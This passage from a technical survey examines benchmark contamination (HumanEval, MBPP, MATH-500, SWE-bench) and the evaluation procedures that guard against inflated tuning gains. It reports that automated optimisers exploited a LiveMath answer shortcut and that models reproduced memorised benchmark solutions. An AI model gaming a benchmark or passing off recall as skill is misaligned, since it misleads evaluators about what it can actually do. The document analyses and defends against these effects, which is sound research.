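4. Flag the item if any run turns up.

The invented ferry problem used earlier reads: "A ferry makes 6 crossings a day with 45 passengers on each. A third of the passengers are children, who pay $2. Adults pay $5. How much does the ferry collect in a day?" It has 34 words and therefore 22 runs of 13 words, and an exact copy on a web page would match all 22. The page might instead have a paraphrase: "Six times a day, a boat carries 45 people over the river. One in three is a child and pays $2, and everyone else pays $5. What are the day's takings?" The answer is still $1,080, but the longest run the two texts share is "a day", so the check would find no match.

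Code is even harder to match, because renaming a variable changes the text but not the program. Instructions that differ by only one word can also need completely different programs. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) compares an instruction to return true if a string is a float with one to return true if it is a verb. Overlap checks can also raise false alarms on HotpotQA and DROP, whose paragraphs come from Wikipedia. Most models train on Wikipedia, so a match on the paragraph doesn't show that the model saw the question.

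In 2024, Riddell and colleagues searched two open training collections for HumanEval problems, using tools designed to detect plagiarised code. According to Matton and colleagues, the search found 12.2% of the 164 problems (about 20) in The Pile, a general text collection, and 18.9% (about 31) in The Stack, a collection of source code. A separate search for exact copies in OSCAR, a web collection, found only two problems (1.22%). Riddell and colleagues also reported that the ranking of models stayed the same after they removed the overlapping items.

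### How HumanEval and MBPP leak

Three years after HumanEval came out, Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for its prompts and got at least 43 hits for each, with a median of 99. Many were exact copies of the dataset. These copies don't prove that a particular model trained on them, since developers try to filter such files out. But when the team gave a commercial model shortened HumanEval prompts that left the task unclear, it still produced the exact reference solution.

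Leaks can also come from synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another language model. If that model was trained on HumanEval, it may produce problems much like HumanEval's, and a filter for exact copies will miss them. Matton and colleagues found many near-equivalents of HumanEval problems in evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set of 110,000 examples. When they added this set to the training data for Cohere's Command R, the model's HumanEval score rose by 9 points and its MBPP score by 2.

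The score on LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set the team had written themselves, did not change. Leakage could explain this, but so could the limited variety of short, self-contained Python exercises. A large synthetic set may cover most of them without copying from any benchmark. The model would then have learned to do easy exercises, and a harder set like LBPP might not show the improvement.

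LBPP has 161 problems in the style of HumanEval. Annotators with competitive programming experience wrote them from scratch or took ideas from textbooks that are not freely available online. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. The table gives pass@1 for some of the 28 models.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
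|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 74% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 63% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 78% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 48% | 40% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 64% | 34% | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 74% | 67% | 42% | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 63% | 53% | 20% | 19 | 21 |

The drops in score from HumanEval to LBPP are weak evidence of leakage, because LBPP's annotators had to write problems that a strong model failed. The changes in rank are more informative. Mistral Large solved about three more HumanEval problems than GPT-4o but about 21 fewer LBPP problems, a shift that chance would not easily produce. Mistral Large may have seen more of HumanEval than GPT-4o did, or it may just be relatively better at easy problems.

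Matton and colleagues also suspect, on indirect evidence, that developers choose which version of a model to release by its HumanEval score. The effect would be limited. For example, picking the best of 20 versions that all have a true accuracy of 80% would raise the score by at most about 6 points on average, and by less if the versions fail on the same problems.

LBPP is now public, so recent models may well have seen it. Matton and colleagues published it expecting that it, too, would leak.

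### Matching paraphrases

To find reworded copies, Spiesberger and colleagues compared texts by meaning. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data.

1. A program turns each benchmark item and each training text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. For each item, it picks out the training texts with the closest embeddings.
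3. A language model reads each pair and decides whether the training text sets the same task, sets a more general task that includes it, or supplies the key idea.
4. People check a sample of the decisions, 190 pairs in this case.

Every MBPP problem had at least one match, although the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. The training data contained a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list and shares almost no text with the reference solution. All the standard filters together would have removed only 0.57% of the MBPP matches.

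Whether to call this contamination is debatable. Flattening a list is a textbook exercise, and any large collection of Python code will contain it. A model that learned the exercise there has learned something useful. But its MBPP score measures how well it does familiar exercises, and gives much less information about unfamiliar ones.

The team also trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half of MBPP. Its score rose from 46.4% to 55.1% on that half and to 53.6% on the other half. Its score on HumanEval, the control, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact copies instead raised the score on the trained half to 63.0% but barely changed the score on the other half, and HumanEval fell to 49.2%. The model therefore seems to have learned something general about short Python functions from the rewordings, but mostly the particular items from the exact copies. Each score has a standard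 error of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Likelihood of single items

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can try a membership test, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The basic version, like the GSM1k study, measures the probability the model assigns to the text. A high probability can mean that the text was in the training data, or only that it is easy to predict, as a loop over a list would be for any coding model.

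Later versions try to separate the two. Min-K% Prob looks only at the least likely tokens, because a model that hasn't seen the text should give some of them very low probability. Other methods alter the text slightly and measure how much its probability falls. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Duan and colleagues found such tests barely beat guessing on large models. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the difficulty to huge training sets that a model usually goes through only once, so a single text has little effect on it.

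A competition in July 2026 tested the methods on source code. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, collected files that certain open models had trained on and files they had not. The organisers trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by keywords and kept only the files it got wrong, so that entrants couldn't rely on keyword differences. The score was the AUC, the chance that a method rates a random training file above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

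| Method | StarCoder2-3B | Mellum, kept back until the end |
|---|---|---|
| SERSEM, the winner | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| The other four | 0.563 to 0.597 | 0.568 to 0.613 |

SERSEM gives more weight to comments, long names and other things a programmer chose freely, and less to routine syntax. It also requires the model's internal activations, so it doesn't work on closed models. Even with those activations, it puts roughly one pair in four in the wrong order, so it is far too unreliable to show whether a model saw a particular benchmark item. Short items are probably harder still. The other team that entered found that its method did worse with only the first 200 or 300 tokens of each file, and most HumanEval and MBPP items are about that short.

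### Published order against shuffled order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests a whole benchmark file at once. The order of the items in a file is usually arbitrary, so a model should favor that order only if it trained on the file and learned which item follows which.

1. Cut the file into consecutive blocks. GSM8K's released test file has 1,319 problems, so 50 blocks have about 26 problems each.
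2. Compute the log probability that the model assigns to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the problems within the block many times and average the log probabilities.
4. Subtract the shuffled average from the published value.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference over all blocks is above zero.

If a model assigns a higher probability to test items in their published order than in shuffled orders, the difference is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the file, and the t-test limits false positives to a known rate. To measure the method's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with test sets mixed in. The method detected every test set that appeared ten or more times and none that appeared once. It became reliable at about four copies.

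The order test showed no sign of GSM8K leakage in any model tested, with p-values of 0.59 for Llama 2 7B and 0.51 for Mistral 7B. Yet most Mistral models later scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. These results can both be right, because the order test would miss reworded problems, problems in a different order, or a file that appeared only once or twice in the training data.

The method also goes wrong when the published order is not arbitrary. DROP lists the questions about one paragraph together, and any model, even one that had never seen the test, would assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the method to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and flagged several multilingual benchmarks for possible contamination. One of these was XQuAD, which also has several questions per paragraph, so that result might be a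 false alarm. HumanEval presents a different problem because it has only 164 items, and Oren and colleagues checked their method on sets of 500 or more.

### Completing half a problem

The most direct check is to show a model the beginning of an item and ask it to continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba that many researchers use for experiments on mathematics. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which asks how many such n make 2^24 a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

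The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word after reading the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC, another school contest | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

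Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. It is hard to see how a model could reproduce the missing text or answer the truncated problems without having trained on them. The completion rates of zero for the 2025 contests, which were held after these models came out, show that the wording can't normally be guessed from the first 60%. Guessing does play a part when models are given 80% of the text, since Llama 3.1 8B then completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly.

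A model that fails this check may still have trained on the items. It may have learned the method from a solution without being able to repeat the question, or its developers may have trained it not to recite long passages.

### Gains from random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones, including rewards assigned by coin toss. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

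| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Matches the model's own majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Matches a wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Training a model with rewards that carried no information about which answers were right raised its MATH score by more than 20 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the same training or got worse. Unlike most pipeline tuning, this training changes the model's weights, but the result is still a warning for anyone who tunes on MATH.

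Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call code reasoning, the model's habit of writing Python while it works on a problem, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with such code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added only about 8 points, so the shift alone explains at most part of the gain.

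In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain why coin tosses would strengthen a habit. Clipping limits how far one training step can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 50% can rise only to 60%, but a token at 85% never reaches its upper limit, because that would be 102%. Random updates can therefore keep strengthening what the model already tends to write.

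Wu and colleagues accept the clipping argument but think clipping mainly strengthens memorised answers. They trained on randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence about MATH-500. Long sums with decimals differ from contest problems in other ways besides being new, and the team also had to use a graded reward instead of 0 or 1.

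The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, than without it. Without the template, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat what a standard prompt with worked examples achieves without training.

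*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the Spurious Rewards team, shows how sensitive the model is to its prompt. A prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, and the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised it by 15.0%. A prompt optimiser that started from the default prompt could find gains of this size without improving the model's mathematics.

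Later papers disagree about why training on random rewards can raise scores. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the clipping effect is too small for a model to learn from. They also got gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from random rewards and attribute the reported gains to the way the models were scored. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recall.

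*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem, and assigned rewards by coin toss. The model's score on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Since the training contained no real problems, it can't have taught the model any mathematics and must have brought out an ability the model already had. That fits a dormant skill better than leaked answers, although the experiment doesn't rule out some recall on the test problems.

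The results on truncated problems leave little doubt that Qwen2.5 was trained on MATH-500. It is much less certain how much of the gain from random rewards comes from recall. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, calls that question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### What OpenAI withdrew in 2026

Some secondary reports say that OpenAI retired HumanEval in February 2026 because of contamination. OpenAI's own statement of 23 February is about SWE-bench Verified and doesn't mention HumanEval. (It also says that the 138 tasks in its audit were ones that o3, an older model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Whale Alert had named GPT-5.2.)

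GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one sign of leakage. In one Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had probably appeared around Django 4.1, so its training data evidently included the later code.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to get the model to reproduce it, and could adapt its prompts to the replies. Another model checked the strongest cases for prompts that gave away the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the extent of the leak is unclear. Using the same procedure, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro.

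### What leakage does to a tuning gain

Leakage can make a tuning gain look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a share m of the test items has leaked and the base model always recalls their answers. On the other items, the seed pipeline solves a share a and the tuned pipeline a share b. The measured gain is then

(1 − m) × (b − a)

If 30% of the items have leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, a real improvement from 50% to 60% shows up as a rise from 65% to 72%. The leak inflates both scores and shrinks the measured gain from 10 points to 7.

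If the model recalls the answers only some of the time, tuning the pipeline can make it return them more often. Suppose the model gives the memorised answer in 40% of its attempts at a leaked problem, and its wrong answers are all different. A pipeline that picks the most common answer from five independent attempts, with ties broken at random, gets about 71% of these problems right. A coding pipeline that can test its programs needs only one correct attempt in five, which it gets 92% of the time. If 30% of the benchmark has leaked, voting adds about 9 percentage points to the score from recall alone. Voting helps just as much when the model works out the answer in 40% of its attempts, so the score can't be used to tell recall from problem-solving.

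OpenAI's questioning of the three models is evidence that a search over prompts can bring out memorised solutions. GPT-5 worked much like a prompt optimiser, except that it had the fix and was used to try to extract it from the models. An ordinary optimiser selects prompts only by score, but it will keep a prompt that helps recall if that prompt also scores better.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to about ten copies had little effect on scores, but at around 100 copies scores rose steeply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the models had memorised the text and learned no mathematics. There is also evidence that sampling can disrupt this recall.

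These memorised solutions were sensitive to sampling temperature. Scores held up at temperatures up to about 0.56, but at a temperature of 1 the most contaminated models lost up to 97.5% of their accuracy, while models with little contamination lost about half. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, the model produces 100 tokens without an error 37% of the time, and 400 tokens only 2% of the time.

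By this account, a pipeline that samples varied drafts at a high temperature should recall fewer long MATH solutions per draft than a single call at temperature zero. Recall of the short programs in HumanEval and MBPP should drop less. AFlow ran GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, which favours recall in both the seed and the tuned workflow. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had only 344 million parameters and could hardly do mathematics, so a large model that combines partial memory with real skill may behave differently.

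None of these studies tuned a pipeline on leaked and clean items side by side. The closest comparison is between two AIME exams in Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiments. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, part of which the model can recite. On AIME 2025, which it can't have seen, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. We would expect this pattern if leakage inflates gains, but each exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two or three problems.

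Randomly splitting a leaked benchmark can't reveal that a model has seen its items, perhaps not even if all the leaked items land in the validation half. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose by the same amount on the other half, which the model had never trained on. Accuracy on a different set of detective stories stayed at 28%, but this is only weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because guessing would score about 24%. In a more realistic test, the 10,000 training examples included four rewordings of each item in the first half, and scores on the unseen half were still 10 to 11 points higher than without the rewordings.

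## Evaluation procedures that guard against inflated gains

A test set guards against selection overfitting only while nobody uses it to make choices, and it needs enough items to measure the gain. Two procedures from 2026 address these conditions. HarnessOpt-Bench gives the optimiser no access to the test items. After a search ends, SIREN estimates how well the result would hold on new items.

### A sealed test set

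In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues give a language model a simple agent, the seed, and let it change almost any of the agent's code. They put 20% of each task's items in the development set, 40% in the validation set and 40% in the test set. A run goes like this:

1. The optimiser reads the development items and edits the agent. The system saves every version.
2. It requests scores, which are detailed for development items and only an overall figure for validation items. The budget is four full passes over each set, plus a cap on the tokens that the agent uses.
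3. It names one final version.
4. A separate server runs that version three times on every test item and averages the results.

The published result is the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved:

g = (final − seed) / (1 − seed)

If the seed scores 34.1% and the final version 75.6%, the agent has gained 41.5 of the 65.9 points available, so g is 0.63. Dividing by the points available makes tasks with different starting scores easier to compare, but it magnifies noise when the seed is already good. If a seed solves 95% of HumanEval, each further problem the final version solves adds 0.12 to g.

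Ursekar and colleagues also publish a resolution band for each task and treat differences smaller than the band as unresolved. To compute it, they scored the same agent twice on the same items, took the typical difference and converted it to the scale of g. The bands range from 0.035 to 0.066. They account for variation between runs but not for the choice of test items. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has 36 test items, so a score of 46% could have a standard error of up to 8 points from the choice of items alone.

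Ursekar and colleagues report 111 scored runs in which five models acted as optimisers, each through at least two coding tools. In most runs, the submitted agent's test score was lower than the best validation score the optimiser had seen. They conclude only that the best validation score is too optimistic. Either selection overfitting or a harder test set would produce this pattern. Comparing gains over the seed instead of scores would help, because the seed's scores on the two sets would show how much the sets differ in difficulty.

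The team also ran ready-made agents on the same test items with the same base models. The table shows the best normalised gain on each task, converted back into a score.

| Task | Development, validation and test items | Seed | Best optimised agent | Best ready-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 49, 98, 99 | 34.1% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 33, 66, 66 | 46.2% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
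| Terminal-Bench | 17, 36, 36 | 24.1% | 46.1% | 60.7% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 33, 66, 66 | 0% | 49% | 50.8% |

The last two columns are slightly too high because they report the best of several test scores. Even so, the optimisers did little better than publicly available software, and on Terminal-Bench they did much worse. The gains over the seeds are large partly because the seeds were deliberately simple. A sealed test set can confirm that a gain carries over to new items, but the gain may still be over a weak starting point.

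Keeping the test set sealed also doesn't stop an optimiser from adapting to features that all three sets share. Ursekar and colleagues suggest slightly varying the items, tools and scoring code between runs.

### The winner's score and the procedure's score

Someone who wants to use an optimiser on a new problem needs to know the score to expect after rerunning the whole search, not the score that made one candidate the winner. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the AFlow team) write this expected score as

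θ(B) = E[score of a(B, D) on a new item]

where D is a random set of development items, B is the tuning budget and a(B, D) is the candidate that the optimiser returns. The average covers different development sets, the optimiser's own random choices and new items.

Their method, SIREN, needs a pool of evaluation items that the optimiser hasn't used:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates when the search ends.
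2. Split the pool at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher scores getting more weight.
4. Score every candidate on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

A candidate with score sₖ gets the weight

exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidate.

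SIREN computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap over items. An item can affect the estimate by changing the weights or the second-half scores, and SIREN adds up both effects over all the splits. It then multiplies each item's total (after subtracting the average) by a random normal number, adds up the results and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of these sums gives the interval, without another search.

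Smooth weights matter for this calculation because, if the method simply picks the higher scorer, one item can change the winner when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations with near ties, nominal 95% intervals for that method contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

Another simulation compared two systems on 500 items. One had three candidates and the other had between three and 50, all with the same true accuracy. The top-scoring candidate's score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. When one system had three candidates and the other had 50, the one with 50 scored higher 94% of the time. SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.3 points of the truth on average, and its intervals for the two systems always overlapped, so neither counted as better. Requiring intervals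 not to overlap is a stricter standard than comparing two scores, so the difference isn't entirely due to better estimates.

### When the weighting decides the result

Zhang and colleagues then tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used random search and DSPy with four budgets each, which gave 176 comparisons between a tuned pipeline and the default. Judging which was better by the winner's own score gave a different result from the paper's reference in 67 comparisons, while SIREN gave a different result in nine.

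These counts make SIREN look better than it is, because the reference uses the same smooth weights with τ = 1. Scores are fractions between 0 and 1, so this setting gives all candidates nearly equal weight. Suppose three candidates score 40%, 34% and 30% on the first half and 36%, 35% and 31% on the second. Their weights are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and SIREN reports 34.1%, almost the plain average of 34.0%. A team that picked the first candidate would get 36% on the second half. With τ = 0.01, that candidate would get over 99% of the weight.

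Two of the reversed conclusions show why this matters. The fourth column gives scores obtained by repeatedly picking the best candidate on one half of the items and scoring it on the other half.

| Model and tuning method | Default | Winner's own score | Best on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3, DSPy | 16.9% | 17.4% | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-3.5, random search | 19.2% | 23.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

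Mistral's apparent gain disappears on held-out items, so its best candidate probably scored highest by chance. Phi-3.5's gain of about 4 points remains, because its best candidate does equally well on items that weren't used to select it. SIREN reports a loss for Phi-3.5 because it averages in the weaker candidates, which nobody would use.

Comparing the two middle columns across all the results gives a better estimate of selection overfitting in these experiments. Held-out scoring lowered the winner's score by 0.7 to 0.9 points on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. Part of that drop comes from choosing with only half the items. The best-of-K calculation would predict a small effect, since the shortlists had six or ten candidates and the pools had more than 1,000 questions.

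In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues judge each method against its own target instead. The winner's score and SIREN then do about equally well, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points and 165 correct comparisons each. But this check draws its "new" data from the same table of scores, so it can't detect luck that affected the whole table.

SIREN's guarantee also covers less than θ(B), because it applies to one completed search with a fixed shortlist and doesn't include the variation between searches. To examine that variation, the team reran a search on the law questions with five development sets and two random seeds for each. The 95% interval for the difference between the single run's smooth-weighted result and the average result of the returned prompts ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, which is too wide to show that the two agree to within a point.

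### Dividing 164 problems

HumanEval has only 164 problems, too few for development, validation and testing together. HarnessOpt-Bench's proportions would give about 33 for development, 66 for validation and 65 for testing. If 20 candidates all had 50% accuracy and independent errors, the winner's score on the 66 validation problems would overstate its accuracy by 11.5 points on average. AFlow's split leaves 131 problems for testing but only 33 for choosing among candidates.

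Zhang and colleagues randomly split HumanEval+ into 100 and 64 problems, 164 times, with 18 sampling temperatures as the candidates. At the smaller budget, the winning temperature's own score was on average 2.6 points above the reference. Choosing on half of the 64 problems and scoring on the other half removed nearly all of this average overestimate, but individual estimates were still off by 4.3 points on average. SIREN's estimates were off by 1.4 points, but its result on whether tuning had helped still differed from the reference in 49 of the 164 splits.

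Each test problem should serve for both the seed and the tuned pipeline, so that a paired test can compare them. If b problems go from wrong to right, c go from right to wrong and b is larger, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × Σ C(b+c, i) / 2^(b+c), summed over i from b to b+c

In the exact form of McNemar's test, ten problems gained and four lost give a p-value of 0.18, so a net gain of six out of 131 isn't convincing. Pairing is still worthwhile. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that a paired test typically needs less than half as many items as the standard unpaired formula requires.

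With five problems gained and none lost, p is 0.06, and with six it is 0.03, so at least six problems must change before any result is significant at the 5% level. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that if a change fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none, a test with 60 tasks has a 7.9% chance of detecting it, and 157 tasks are needed for an 80% chance. By the same calculation, the chance is 11% with 65 HumanEval problems, 64% with 131 and 83% with all 164.

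Most changes also break something. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest gain that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

2.80 × √(d/n)

Here n is the number of test items and d is the share of items on which the two pipelines get different results.

| Test items | Six items, in points | Detectable gain if 10% of results differ | Detectable gain if 20% differ |
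|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 9.2 | none | 15.5 |
| 131 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| 164 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 664 (HumanEval and the MBPP test set) | 0.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In the first row, the formula gives 11 points when 10% of results differ, but the gain can be at most 10 points in that case. A three-way split of HumanEval is therefore suitable only for very large gains.

### Repeating and cross-validating the search

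An optimiser can also produce different results each time it runs a search. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Kimi K3 achieved a normalised gain of 0.23 on OfficeQA in one run and 0.59 in another with the same set-up. Rerunning only the final pipeline wouldn't reveal this variation. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing requests, advises anyone claiming a gain of a few points to repeat the training with several random seeds.

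*Beyond Prompts* (2026) draws new development, validation and test sets for each seed, so one run's test items may be another's development items. This is fair because each pipeline is tested only on items that its own search didn't use, but the runs aren't fully independent.

Cross-validation organises these repeats so that every item serves as a test item. For HumanEval, it could work as follows:

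1. Before any tuning, write down the seed pipeline, the baseline, the budget and the statistical test.
2. Divide the 164 problems at random into five groups of 32 or 33, with near-duplicates in the same group.
3. Set one group aside. Use about 41 of the other problems for development and 90 for validation, and run the complete search.
4. Run the selected pipeline, the seed and an equal-cost baseline three times each on the group set aside.
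5. Do the same for the other four groups, starting a new search from the original seed each time.
6. Repeat everything with a new random division and a new seed for the optimiser.
7. Report the average gain with an interval, the items gained and lost, the range over the ten searches and the total cost.

The interval can be found by resampling the 164 problems with replacement many times, keeping all the results for one problem together, computing the average gain each time, and taking the middle 95% of these averages. This interval will probably be a little too narrow, because any two searches in the same round share about three quarters of their problems.

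The result describes the optimiser rather than one pipeline, since each search may return a different one. To get a pipeline for use, the team would run the search once more on all 164 problems. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of cross-validation on the law questions, with five groups and four seeds. The returned prompts averaged 32.4% on the held-out questions, close to SIREN's average estimate of 32.7%, but the test covered only one model and one search method.

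With 20 candidates per search, the ten searches would take about 29,000 pipeline runs. These would cost roughly $11 at the price of AFlow's HumanEval workflow on GPT-4o mini, plus the cost of the optimiser's own calls and any extra calls by the baseline. Stronger models cost far more. One AFlow search and test on GPQA Diamond with GPT-5 cost $275, so ten would cost about $2,750. A team that can't afford this could run fewer searches and make a weaker claim.

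Pooling benchmarks is another way to get more test items. Adding MBPP's 500 test problems to HumanEval would halve the smallest detectable gain. Pooling also makes the result depend less on any one suite. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), the configuration with the best validation score lost more than 10 points on the test set for three of eight benchmarks, but lost less than 4 points or improved on the other five. A report should still give each benchmark's result separately, because a large gain on one can hide a loss on another.

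### Shortcuts that survive the test

More items and more searches don't help if the whole benchmark has a shortcut. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports one in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of the 35 questions used for tuning, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was always the right answer. Three different optimisers found this pattern and added an instruction to choose that option. With the smallest base model, one tuned pipeline correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

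A sealed test would count this as a gain. Ding and colleagues therefore make two further measurements. They remove the shortcuts from the tuned pipeline, and they give the seed as much computing as the tuned pipeline uses, for example by running it ten times and taking a vote. This divides the gain into three parts:

- shortcuts = tuned − tuned without shortcuts
- extra computing = seed with equal computing − seed
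- remainder = tuned without shortcuts − seed with equal computing

In the 21 experiments with a significant gain on the tuning items, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 used LiveMath or ALFWorld, a simulated household where simple fixed rules work well. On SWE-bench Verified, shortcuts explained 23% of the gain in one experiment and none in the other four. An AI agent identified the shortcuts and a person checked them, so the result also depends on what they considered a shortcut.

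Choosing by validation score helped only partly, improving the test score in 10 of 16 experiments and lowering it in the other six. *VERSE* (2026) had better results on coding tasks, where the version with the best validation score matched or beat the last version in 15 of 18 runs.

The optimiser may also know the benchmark already. Ding and colleagues suspect this for ALFWorld, because the optimiser's rules covered objects and tasks beyond those in the tuning set. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes precautions such as hiding the validation runs, giving every method the same budget and using the same model as optimiser and base model. But its optimiser begins by searching for public information about the task, which could bring in benchmark-specific advice, and separating tuning and test items wouldn't reveal this.

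Exposing such shortcuts requires changing the test as well. *Bad Genius* (2026) runs the same held-out tasks under altered rules and checks how much of the gain remains. *VERSE* tunes on Python projects and also tests on newer tasks, most of them in other programming languages. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) adds new tasks in a second phase, where GEPA's earlier gains transferred weakly or turned into losses.

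Gains from extra computation need their own comparison because they often carry over to new items. On CREATE, a test of creative associations, running the untuned seed pipeline more times recovered 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat the tuned pipeline for a Qwen model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives independent attempts, repeated revision and automatic redesign the same budget. Ding and colleagues reported that redesign did not reliably beat the two simpler methods.

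The table matches the main safeguards to the three kinds of inflation. Lumer and colleagues used topic separation for their research agent. Contamination checks include text searches and completion tests.

| Guard | Selection overfitting | Contamination | Benchmark-specific fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Catches it if nobody uses the test scores to choose; a small test set may be too noisy | Misses it, because leaked items fall on both sides | Misses it, because both sides share the same conventions |
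| Topic-separated split | Catches it, including answers copied into the prompt that would help on related items | Misses it if the base model saw all the topics | Catches fit to particular topics; misses shared formats and shortcuts |
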